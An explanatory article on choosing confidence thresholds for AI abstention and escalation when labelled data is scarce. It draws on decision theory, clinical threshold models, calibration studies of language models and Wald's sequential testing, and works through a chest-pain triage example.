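# Setting stopping and escalation thresholds for AI decisions without labelled data

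## What a confidence threshold decides and what labels are needed for

A confidence threshold is the lowest confidence at which an automated system may commit to an answer. Below it, the system abstains (gives no answer) and may then gather more evidence or escalate the case to a person or a more capable system. C. K. Chow formalised the trade-off between making errors and abstaining in 1970 (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*). In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued that medical AI should be able to answer "I don't know", and found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for doing so.

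Developers usually set the threshold with labelled data, meaning cases with known correct answers. They keep some of these cases out of training as a validation set, run the system on them, and choose a threshold based on the number of errors at each possible value. But a hospital or agency that wants to use a system often has no such cases, or will have them only much later. Whether anything can replace them depends on which part of setting the threshold requires labels.

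### A chest-pain system

An emergency department might use a system to assess people with chest pain. The system uses the patient's age, symptoms, heart tracing and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, to compute the probability that the patient is not having a heart attack. It can send the patient home, order another blood test or call a doctor.

*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar real system, CoDE-ACS, built from the records of 10,038 patients in Scotland and tested on 10,286 others from seven earlier studies. CoDE-ACS only advises doctors. After one blood test, it put 61% of the test patients in a low-probability group and 10% in a high-probability group. The remaining 29% would have needed a second test. The imaginary department sees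 1,000 patients in roughly those proportions, and its system sends people home at a confidence of 99% or more.

| Stated confidence that there is no heart attack | What the system does | Patients | Heart attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | Sends the patient home | 600 | 3 |
| 40% to just under 99% | Orders another test | 300 | 47 |
| Under 40% | Calls a doctor | 100 | 75 |
| All | | 1,000 | 125 |

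Confidence is the probability the system assigns to its answer being correct. Here the answer is "no heart attack", and the system gives it only by sending someone home, since in the other two rows somebody or something will look again. Residual uncertainty is the probability that the answer is wrong, given the evidence when the system commits. It depends on the evidence as well as the patient. Troponin takes time to rise, so a low reading one hour after the pain began leaves more residual uncertainty than the same reading after six hours. The tolerance is the highest residual uncertainty at which the system may commit, and it equals one minus the threshold. The threshold here is 99%, so the tolerance is 1%.

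The remaining two terms describe the whole group. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Selective error is the share of wrong answers among those cases, here 3 of 600, or 0.5%. It does not count the 122 heart attacks in the lower rows. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective error as the risk of a "silent" failure. In this example, the three patients who received wrong answers have already left. Lowering the threshold to zero would raise coverage to 100% and selective error to 12.5%. Calling a doctor for everyone would avoid silent failures, but coverage would fall to zero and the system would serve no purpose.

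A tolerance limits the risk for each patient, while selective error is the error rate across all the patients sent home. Suppose 500 of the 600 patients have a residual uncertainty of 0.2% and the other 100 have one of 5%. The expected number of missed heart attacks is then 1 + 5 = 6, which is a selective error of 1%. The department would meet a 1% target for selective error even though it sent 100 people home at a risk of 5%. A tolerance of 1% for each patient prevents this, provided that the stated confidence is right.

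Confidence in this sense also differs from how stable a prediction is when the model is retrained. Kompa and colleagues retrained a heart-disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of its data and compared two patients with similar average predicted risks, 55% and 65%. One patient's prediction varied about twice as much as the other's across the retrained models. They would flag a patient with such variable predictions for more information, whatever the average.

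### Two questions behind one number

A 99% confidence threshold involves two separate questions: how much remaining uncertainty is acceptable given the stakes, and whether the system is right 99 times in 100 when it reports 99% confidence.

How much error to allow is a value judgement that labelled cases cannot settle. CoDE-ACS scores the probability of a heart attack from 0 to 100, and its developers let each hospital choose its own cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from three to two reduces the share of patients in the low-probability group after one blood test from 61% to 50%, and raises the share of heart attacks the system catches from 97.9% to 98.8%. Per 1,000 patients, about 110 more people wait for a second test and about one fewer heart attack is missed. Measuring this trade-off required labelled cases. Whether the lower cut-off is worthwhile depends on how crowded the department is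 and how bad a missed heart attack is compared with a few hours' wait. People can discuss and put figures on both without labelled cases.

People who have the same labels can disagree about how much accuracy to give up in order to decide more cases early. In a comparison on 5,634 patients, CoDE-ACS put 57% in the low-probability group at presentation, and 99.7% of these had no heart attack. A standard pathway of blood tests at arrival and after one hour could rule out only 27% at presentation, but 99.9% of these had no heart attack. Doudesis and colleagues called the two accuracies similar. A later review, *Acute coronary syndromes*, treated the standard pathway's small advantage as a safety concern that needed further evaluation.

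The usual way to check whether answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time is to compare them with the truth. Establishing the truth can take a lot of work. For CoDE-ACS, two clinicians independently reviewed each patient's records and investigations, and a third decided when they disagreed. An easier substitute is the diagnosis code in the hospital's files. *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI* (Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues, 2026) compared codes for acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks, with the treating team's documented diagnosis in 619,599 emergency visits. The codes picked up 94.4% of true cases, but only 72.4% of the patients with the code had the condition. In most of the other cases, doctors had suspected it and later ruled it out. Even a hospital with plenty of labels may therefore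 need to check their accuracy.

### Calibration and ranking

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches reality. In the notation of Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, the condition is

P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

Of the patients to whom the system assigns a 99% probability of no heart attack, 99 in 100 should turn out not to have one. At 70%, the figure should be 70 in 100.

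Ranking is a different property. A score ranks well when patients without a heart attack tend to get higher confidence than patients with one. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the first group scores above a randomly chosen member of the second. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score leaves it unchanged but changes what "99%" means.

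When a disease is rare, developers often duplicate the records of sick patients until they make up half of the training data. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on ten clinical datasets. In one dataset of 4,407 people with new chest pain, 11.1% had seriously narrowed heart arteries. The AUC was 0.76 with or without the duplication, but the duplicated version overstated each patient's odds of disease by a factor of about eight, so someone with a true risk of 5% would get a stated risk of about 30%. The factor was about eight because duplication changed the ratio of healthy to sick patients from 8:1 to 1:1.

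A threshold on an uncalibrated score does not fix any error rate. If the system in the imaginary department overstates the odds of a heart attack by the same factor of eight, a patient needs a true risk below about 0.13% to reach a confidence of 99%, and perhaps 200 of the 1,000 do. Almost none of those 200 has a heart attack, but the other 800 wait. If the system instead understates the odds by a factor of eight, a patient with a true risk of 7.5% goes home with a stated confidence of 99%. The system then discharges the original 600 patients and perhaps 150 more, whose true risk averages 4%, and nine of the discharged patients have heart attacks instead of three. The threshold and the order of the patients are the same in every version, but selective error is about 0.1% when the odds are overstated, 0.5% when they are calibrated and 1.2% when they are understated. With a worse distortion,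 it could be far higher.

Terven and colleagues tested recalibration on a language model, Qwen3-14B, answering 2,000 trivia questions. They let through only answers whose score exceeded a threshold of 65% or 85%, which should keep the error rate below 35% or 15% respectively. With the raw score, the model answered 71.0% of the questions, averaged over the two thresholds, and 35.7% of its answers were wrong, more than even the looser threshold allows. They then recalibrated the score on 500 other questions with known answers, which left the AUC unchanged at 0.779. The share of questions answered fell to 20.2% and the error rate to 23.0%, and only two of the 2,000 answers passed the stricter threshold.

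Stated confidence can be even less accurate in much stronger models. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 attempts included in the results, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. A threshold of 80% would have let through nine attempts, six of which failed. The stated chances still ranked the problems better than random ordering would, with an AUC of 0.714. The model settled 23.5% of the 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more, against 7.1% of the rest.

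Correcting a model's stated confidence takes labels because models are not all overconfident by the same amount. On 500 medical exam questions, Tahermazandarani and colleagues found GPT-5 right 82% to 84% of the time and slightly less confident than that, while the other four models they tested were less well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. Five did worse than random guessing among four options with a constant stated confidence of 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it, so a model's age is no guide to the correction it needs.

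Calibration is fairly easy to repair with labels. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) calls it the fixable part, since standard methods can rescale a score afterwards, whereas no rescaling that keeps the order can improve the ranking. Without labels, a department may still be able to use the ranking. For example, it can have its one free doctor see the hundred highest-risk patients first, which requires only the order, though confirming that the order is any good takes labels. But the department cannot tell the people it sends home that their risk is under 1%.

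### Four ways to have no labels

"No labels" can mean no cases at all, as when a hospital opens its first chest-pain unit. Its staff can still decide how much risk to accept, work out whether a further test could change the decision, or adopt someone else's limit. But with no cases to check the system's confidence against, they have to trust it.

A hospital may instead have a year of its own records without reliable diagnoses. It can still count how many patients any threshold would send home, because coverage depends only on the scores. It can also check whether the system gives the same answer twice and whether the patients resemble those in the training data. But it cannot estimate selective error without adding an assumption. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes estimates that use the model's own confidence, or a second model's answers as stand-in labels, and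 notes that inaccurate stand-ins bias the estimates.

Sometimes the labels exist but come from elsewhere. The hospital can then borrow a threshold by assuming that its patients are like the others. Distribution shift, a difference between the two groups, can make that assumption wrong. In the main test of CoDE-ACS, 75.5% of patients with a high score had a heart attack, compared with 61.5% in a group from the United States, where heart attacks were rarer. The low score still performed well in the US group. Terven and colleagues got worse results when they applied their trivia calibration to another set of factual questions. At the 65% threshold, 63.2% of the answers were marked wrong, although the strict automatic grader had rejected some valid ones.

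Finally, labels may arrive late, or only for some patients. A department can start with a cautious threshold and correct it as outcomes come in, but those outcomes are a skewed sample. Patients who stay get a full diagnosis, while those who went home may have a heart attack in another town, and selective error depends on their cases. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that the system's advice can also change the outcome that would have tested it. If a doctor treats a patient early because of an alarm, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Leaving some patients untreated for comparison would show this, but is often unethical. Many developers also have no plan to monitor their tools after release. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a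 review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had such a plan.

### Six proposals

There are six main proposals for setting a threshold when no labelled data is available. The first bases it on how serious each possible error would be, which people can estimate without labels. The second has the system stop testing once no further test it could reasonably run is likely to change the decision. The third tries to use agreement, between a model's repeated answers or between different models, as a sign that an answer is correct. The fourth is to label a small sample of cases from the place where the system will be used. The fifth, a newer approach, has the language model itself weigh the risk of error, after being told how serious an error would be or being trained with penalties for mistakes. In the sixth, a regulator or hospital sets the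 error limit by rule, or requires a person to review certain decisions however confident the system is.

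## Deriving the threshold from the cost of an error

The oldest way to set a threshold without labelled cases comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. If a system's confidence is calibrated, the threshold depends only on the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of escalating. Chow worked out the rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and medicine had a similar rule within a few years.

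### Chow's rule

Suppose a system has an answer with confidence *p*. It can commit, in which case it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, or it can escalate. A correct answer costs nothing, and an escalation costs the same whatever the truth turns out to be. Then

expected cost of committing = (1 − *p*) × cost of an error

expected cost of escalating = cost of an escalation.

The system should commit when committing is cheaper. Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives the condition

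1 − *p* < cost of an escalation ÷ cost of an error.

The left side is the residual uncertainty, so the right side is the tolerance. The derivation assumes that whoever takes over the case gets it right. Escalation is worth less if the reviewer can make mistakes.

Suppose the chest-pain department judges a missed heart attack to be 100 times as bad as keeping a patient for another look. The tolerance is then 1/100, or 1%, and the threshold is 99%. If 1,000 patients each have a confidence of exactly 99%, sending them all home means missing ten heart attacks, which is as bad as keeping all 1,000 for another look. At 99.5% confidence, sending them home means missing five, which is only as bad as 500 further looks, so the department should send them home. At 98% it means missing 20, which is as bad as 2,000 further looks, so the department should keep them.

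| Cost of an error, in escalations | Tolerance | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% |
| 50 | 2% | 98% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to put a monetary value on a heart attack. When errors cost little relative to review, the rule can give low confidence thresholds. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of human review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly pay, and set it at about 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error. Chow's rule then gives an error tolerance of 64%, so a moderation system with those costs should keep any answer with more than 36% confidence, including many that are probably wrong, because reviewing them would cost more on average than leaving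 the errors in.

This derivation assumes that the system's confidence is calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved in *Act or Escalate?* that one minus the cost ratio is then the only threshold that minimises expected cost, and that expected cost grows with any constant bias in the confidence. A system that overstates its confidence by one percentage point behaves as if its threshold were one point lower. This hardly matters at a threshold of 75%, but at 99% it doubles the accepted chance of error from 1% to 2%. More serious errors therefore require more exact calibration.

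Calibration only has to be good enough to show which side of the threshold a probability falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if an escalation costs a fifth as much as an error, it is enough to know that the probability is above 80%. Whether it is 88% or 96% doesn't change the decision. For serious errors, though, the probabilities near 99% have to be accurate, and these are hard to get right. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested models that choose among options described in text. They report that a single correction applied to the whole confidence range can fail at the top, where an extreme cost ratio puts the threshold. They also advise making the probabilities match reality first, then using the costs to choose the threshold. Adjusting the probabilities to lower the cost would distort the probabilities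 used in the formula.

### Treating, withholding and testing

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the same reasoning to medicine in 1975. Their question was how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the definitions. The benefit is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. The doctor should treat when

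probability of disease > harm ÷ (harm + benefit).

This formula differs slightly from Chow's because it counts harm only to people without the disease, whereas Chow's counts a penalty for every escalation. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses the medical version for emergency triage. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, patients are referred when their probability of an emergency exceeds 1 in 11. Chow's rule would set the limit at 1 in 10. If a missed emergency is 100 times as bad, the two limits are 0.99% and 1%.

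Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, calculates a treatment threshold for a patient with a suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs and kill. Drugs that prevent clotting occasionally cause fatal bleeding. Habbema assumes that a patient with a clot has a 10% risk of death without treatment and 2% with it. A patient with no clot has a 1% risk of fatal bleeding with treatment and no risk without it. The benefit of treatment is therefore eight percentage points and the harm is one, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 8), or 11.1%. The doctor should treat any patient whose probability of a clot is above this threshold, including a patient at 15%, who most likely does not have one.

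Often the doctor can also order a test. For this case, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and should test in between and base the decision on the result.

The test in Habbema's example is venography, an X-ray of the veins, which Habbema assumes is always accurate but kills 0.2% of patients. Compared with doing nothing, venography lowers the risk for patients who have a clot by eight percentage points, so it is worth doing when 8% × probability of a clot exceeds 0.2%, which means the probability of a clot is above 2.5%. Compared with treating at once, it spares patients without a clot the 1% bleeding risk, so it is worth doing when 1% × probability of no clot exceeds 0.2%,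 which means the probability of a clot is below 80%. Habbema's assumptions give the following expected deaths among 1,000 patients with the same probability of a clot.

| Probability of a clot | No treatment | Treatment at once | Venography first | Fewest deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 10.1 | 2.2 | No treatment |
| 5% | 5.0 | 10.5 | 3.0 | Venography |
| 30% | 30.0 | 13.0 | 8.0 | Venography |
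| 90% | 90.0 | 19.0 | 20.0 | Treatment |

Most tests make mistakes. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas for an imperfect test that does no harm itself. They use its sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears):

testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × harm ÷ [(1 − specificity) × harm + sensitivity × benefit]

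test-treatment threshold = specificity × harm ÷ [specificity × harm + (1 − sensitivity) × benefit].

With the same harm and benefit as before, a harmless scan with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be worth doing when the probability of a clot is between about 0.7% and 54%. Below that range, a clot would be too unlikely to treat even after a positive result, and above it, a clot would be too likely to leave untreated even after a negative one. The imaginary chest-pain system has the same three zones.

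The right threshold depends on whether the probability refers to a diagnosis or a future event. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the standard formula counts the same risk twice if the "disease" is the event that doctors are trying to prevent, such as a second clot in someone who has already had one. In that case, they assume the patient has the underlying condition and compare the risk of the event with a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If treatment seriously harms 1% of patients and prevents 80% of new clots, the threshold is 1.25%. The distinction matters for a system that predicts future events because its output can look just like the probability of a diagnosis.

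### When errors differ in severity

Chow's rule in its simplest form gives every wrong answer the same cost. Suppose a system diagnoses two patients who have chest pain with "muscle strain", at 90% confidence for each. The remaining 10% is acid reflux for the first patient, a woman of 25, and a heart attack for the second, a man of 60. A single threshold has to treat them alike, sending both home if it is set at 90% and both to a doctor if it is set at 99%.

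The remedy is to drop the threshold and compare the expected loss of each action:

expected loss of an action = sum, over all possible conditions, of (probability of the condition × cost of the action if that is the condition).

The system then takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose calling a doctor has a loss of 1, untreated reflux 0.5 (a few uncomfortable days), and a missed heart attack 100. Sending the woman home has an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, far below the loss from a call, so she can safely leave. Sending the man home has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, so he should see the doctor. A third patient, with 98% confidence in muscle strain and a 2% chance of a heart attack, should also see the doctor because sending that patient home has an expected loss of 2, even though the system is more confident in this diagnosis than in the woman's.

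Emergency medicine has long based its thresholds on the cost of an error. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes safe triage as a series of decisions in which one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms, so picking the most likely diagnosis is the wrong goal. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a low probability can count as "high risk" if a miss would do enough harm.

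The costs can also depend on where the system is used. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, scores the same choice (refer now, refer today or treat here) under three sets of costs. Where referral is easy, treating an emergency locally has a cost of 50. Where hospitals are nearly full, referring a patient who could have been treated locally has a cost of 8, and missing an emergency has a cost below 50. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with an escalation cost that varies from case to case, which would suit a department where doctors are harder to spare at night.

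A simpler remedy is to set a separate threshold for each answer, as in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000). This helps when some answers are more dangerous to get wrong than others, but it would not separate the two patients above, because they got the same answer and differ in what else they might have. Expected loss can separate them, but the department then needs a calibrated probability for every serious alternative. A stated 2% chance of a heart attack may be harder to check than a stated 98% chance of muscle strain.

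### Comparing a range of thresholds

A department that cannot agree on one cost ratio can look at several. Decision curve analysis, a method that dates from 2006, starts from the fact that every threshold implies a ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not below that. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 80 ÷ 20 = 4. The ratio then serves as an exchange rate between the two kinds of error:

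net benefit = true positives ÷ *n* − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*),

where *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the threshold probability of disease.

In the imaginary department, the system keeps 400 of 1,000 patients for another look, and 122 of them have a heart attack. At a threshold of 1%, each false positive counts for 1/99, so the net benefit is 0.122 − 0.278/99, or 0.119. Keeping all 1,000 patients would give 0.116, and keeping nobody zero. The system's advantage over keeping everyone, 0.003, is equivalent to catching three more heart attacks per 1,000 patients with no extra patient kept. The advantage disappears if the department thinks a missed heart attack is more than 199 times as bad as an unnecessary look, because the three heart attacks the system misses then outweigh the 597 unnecessary looks it avoids.

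A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds, moving the system's cut-off each time. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference", and recommending a model if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* set a range in advance of 5% to 30% for the threshold at which a cell sample is sent to an expert. These thresholds treat a missed cancer as between 19 and 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. On 569 samples, the model beat both referring everyone and referring no one over most of that range.

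Calculating net benefit requires known outcomes, because the calculation uses the numbers of true and false positives. A hospital with no labelled cases can use the exchange rate to see what its threshold implies about the relative harm of false positives and missed cases, but it cannot draw the net benefit curve for its own patients.

### Thresholds read off the shape of a curve

Developers who have labels sometimes set a threshold without considering the cost of errors. In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate, from a written description, the chance that a lung nodule (a small spot on a scan) was cancerous. They sent cases in which the model was unsure to a specialised image-reading network. To define "unsure", they tried every cut-off from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01 and plotted the F1 score, a common accuracy measure, against the share of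 cases that the language model kept. They chose 0.28, the "elbow" of the curve, beyond which further referrals brought little improvement.

That number is a distance from 50%, so the language model answers only when its confidence in "cancer" or "benign" is at least 78%. It answered 76.5% of the cases, and the combined system was wrong on 13.1% of all cases. By Chow's rule, a threshold of 78% implies that an error is about 4.5 times as bad as a referral. The same ratio applies to missed cancers and false alarms, so the system labels a nodule benign even when the chance of cancer is as high as 22%. The image-reading network, which serves as the backstop, is wrong on about 15% of nodules. That justifies a somewhat higher tolerance for error than a perfect backstop would, but 0.28 was not chosen by any such calculation. The F1 score gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, so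 the elbow would stay at 0.28 even if missed cancers became ten times as harmful.

Islam and colleagues instead advise developers to choose a threshold at which the system still catches at least 95% of cancers. This at least gives priority to avoiding missed cancers, the more serious error. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* takes the harm of errors into account in another way. It presents a model that predicts who should go straight to an invasive heart examination, and reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at five thresholds from 5% to 30%, alongside a cut-off from Youden's index, the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. A clinic can choose among the five thresholds according to its own priorities, whereas the Youden cut-off would stay the same even if the harm of a missed case changed.

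### Whether anyone can state the costs

The usual objection to this approach is that nobody knows the costs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that "profit and loss are unknown in most applications" and that measuring them is impossible. It is hard to say, for example, how many hours of waiting equal one missed heart attack.

Research on tuberculosis suggests that people's intuitive thresholds can be far higher than the harms and benefits justify. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations from harms and benefits put the treatment threshold for lung tuberculosis at about 2% to 3%, while most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. In a study of 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the typical intuitive threshold was 25%, but their own estimates of the harms gave a threshold of only 2.9%. Published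 figures gave 5.9%, so their estimates of the individual risks were not far off, and the gap arose when they combined those estimates into a threshold.

One explanation is that doctors regret causing a death by treatment more than failing to prevent one. In a study of 28 professionals in Rwanda, adding regret and financial cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the intuitive 52.5%. In the South Asian study, the same addition slightly lowered the calculated threshold. Doctors' thresholds do respond to the stakes, however. In a South African study using imaginary hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, doctors' threshold was 79.6% for stable patients and 3.4% for unstable ones.

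Decision theorists reply that the costs need not be exact. A department can take the lowest and highest ratios of benefit to harm that anyone on its staff finds reasonable and see whether the action changes. In Habbema's example of the suspected clot, a ratio between 15 to 1 and 5 to 1 puts the treatment threshold between about 6% and 17%. A patient with a 3% probability should not get the drug and a patient with a 40% probability should, whichever ratio in that range is right. The disagreement matters only for probabilities between the two limits, where Habbema would let other considerations decide.

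The reply works well for the two chest-pain patients at 90% confidence. The man should see a doctor if a missed heart attack is more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary call, which hardly anyone would dispute. The woman can go home unless untreated reflux is also more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary call.

A rough estimate of how bad an error is works less well for patients near the threshold. Suppose the department can say only that a missed heart attack is between 50 and 200 times as bad as another look. That puts the threshold between 98% and 99.5%, which corresponds to a risk between 2% and 0.5%. Of its 1,000 patients, say 400 have a stated risk below 0.5%, 200 between 0.5% and 1%, 50 between 1% and 2%, and 350 above 2%. The action then depends on the exact ratio only for the 250 patients between 0.5% and 2%. The department can count them without any labels.

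It can also make the disagreement more concrete. If the 200 patients have an average risk of 0.9%, they include about 1.8 heart attacks, so keeping them all requires roughly 110 further reviews for each heart attack caught. Brom and Weigang call this figure "reviews per avoided error". The stricter rule is worthwhile exactly when an error is worse than that many reviews. The lower cut-off for CoDE-ACS requires a similar number of reviews per heart attack caught. Staff who could never quantify the harm of a heart attack may still be able to say whether 110 further reviews are too many.

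For tuberculosis, the range is too wide to help. A 2% threshold means the benefit of treatment is 49 times the harm, while a 50% threshold means the two are equal. A patient with a 10% probability of the disease would be treated under the 2% threshold but not under the 50% one. A department with a range this wide has to settle what its doctors are weighing before it can learn much from a calculation.

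Any system that decides when to escalate has an implied ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of an escalation, even if nobody states one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight language models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, without giving any costs, and measured the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. By Chow's rule, GPT-5-mini acts as if an error costs about twice as much as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it costs about eleven times as much. Yamin and colleagues studied ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test while wrongly referring about 10% of other cases. They attribute much of this to an unstated priority on avoiding unnecessary visits. That priority does not explain all the missed emergencies, because the probabilities from the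 service's presumed underlying model would have allowed it to catch more at the same rate of false alarms. They add that no single ratio is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably choose different ones.

Another option is to set a limit that is easier to state than a cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets maximum abstention rates and optimizes performance within them. A hospital department might know that its doctors can see 100 extra patients a day even if it cannot put a cost on a missed heart attack. But the method needs labelled cases to measure performance, and the limit reflects the number of doctors, regardless of the danger to patients.

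Uncertainty about costs may also be a smaller problem than poor calibration. Disagreeing over whether a heart attack is 50 or 200 times as bad as another look changes the tolerance by a factor of four. In Andersen and colleagues' study, duplicated training records changed the stated odds of disease by a factor of eight, and most of the language models in Yamin and colleagues' triage tests gave poorly calibrated probabilities. A department can find out how much its staff disagree about costs by asking them, but it cannot discover a calibration error that way.

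## Deciding when to stop asking and testing

Chow's rule compares committing with escalating on the evidence a system already has. Often the system could also get more evidence by asking another question or ordering another test. The threshold then becomes a stopping rule, under which the system gathers evidence while the benefit of the next question or test exceeds the loss from it, then commits or escalates. The confidence at which it stops follows from the losses and how informative the tests are, so in principle nobody has to find it by trial on cases with known answers.

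### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the basic method, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945, after wartime work on inspecting batches of goods. An inspector using it reviews the evidence after every item and stops once it is strong enough to accept or reject the batch. This saves the effort of testing a fixed number of items when the first few are enough to decide.

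The test compares two hypotheses, such as "no heart attack" and "heart attack". It keeps a running ratio, which starts at 1, and multiplies it after each finding by

P(finding | no heart attack) ÷ P(finding | heart attack).

The ratio has two boundaries. Let *a* be the accepted chance of clearing a patient who has a heart attack, and *b* the accepted chance of raising the alarm for one who does not. Then, approximately,

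upper boundary = (1 − *b*) ÷ *a*

lower boundary = *b* ÷ (1 − *a*).

The test result is "no heart attack" above the upper boundary and "heart attack" below the lower one. Between the boundaries, the test continues with another finding. If both accepted error rates are 1%, the boundaries are 99 and 1/99. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer findings on average, provided the findings are independent and of the same kind.

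Multiplying the ratio by the odds before any testing gives the current odds, which can be compared with a tolerance for error. Suppose a system starts at even odds between two answers, and each finding has a 75% chance of favouring the correct one. A favourable finding triples the odds of an answer and an unfavourable one divides them by three, so only the number of favourable findings minus the number of unfavourable ones matters. A 10% tolerance requires odds of 9 to 1, which takes two net favourable findings. A 1% tolerance requires 99 to 1, which takes five (243 to 1), because four give only 81 to 1. A 0.1% tolerance requires 999 to 1, which takes seven (2,187 to 1).

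| Net favourable findings at stopping | Residual uncertainty | Average number of findings collected | Total cost if an error costs as much as 100 findings | Total cost if an error costs as much as 1,000 findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3.2 | 13.2 | 103.2 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 5.6 | 9.1 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 7.8 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 0.41% | 9.9 | 10.3 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 0.14% | 12.0 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
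| 7 | 0.05% | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.4 |

The last two columns add the average number of findings collected to the expected loss from errors, measured in findings. If an error is as bad as 100 findings, the rule with the lowest total stops at four net findings, with a residual uncertainty of 1.2%. If an error is as bad as 1,000, the best rule stops at six, with 0.14%. Making errors ten times as bad therefore cuts the acceptable uncertainty about ninefold, but raises the average number of findings only from 7.8 to 12. Stopping early on clear cases also saves many findings. A system that always collected the same number of findings and followed the majority would need 25 to match the accuracy of the rule that stops at five net findings, which collects about ten on average.

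The number of findings needed also depends on the starting odds. In the imaginary chest-pain department, 875 of 1,000 patients have no heart attack, so the odds start at 7 to 1 against a heart attack, and three net favourable findings are enough to meet a tolerance of 1%.

Calculating the boundaries requires no labelled cases. Calculating the ratio does require data from patients with known diagnoses, because it depends on how often each finding occurs in people with and without the disease. A hospital can use published figures for a common blood test if its patients are similar to those in the studies, but such figures may not exist for a patient's free-text reply to a chatbot.

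### When a test is worth its cost

Wald's test takes the accepted error rates as given. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) instead defines the value of a test as the expected loss of the best action now, minus the average expected loss of the best action once the result is known. A test is worth doing if its value exceeds its cost.

As before, calling a doctor has a loss of 1 and sending home a patient with a heart attack has a loss of 100, so a doctor should see anyone whose risk is above 1%. Suppose the system can order a quick test that detects 90% of heart attacks and clears 90% of patients without one.

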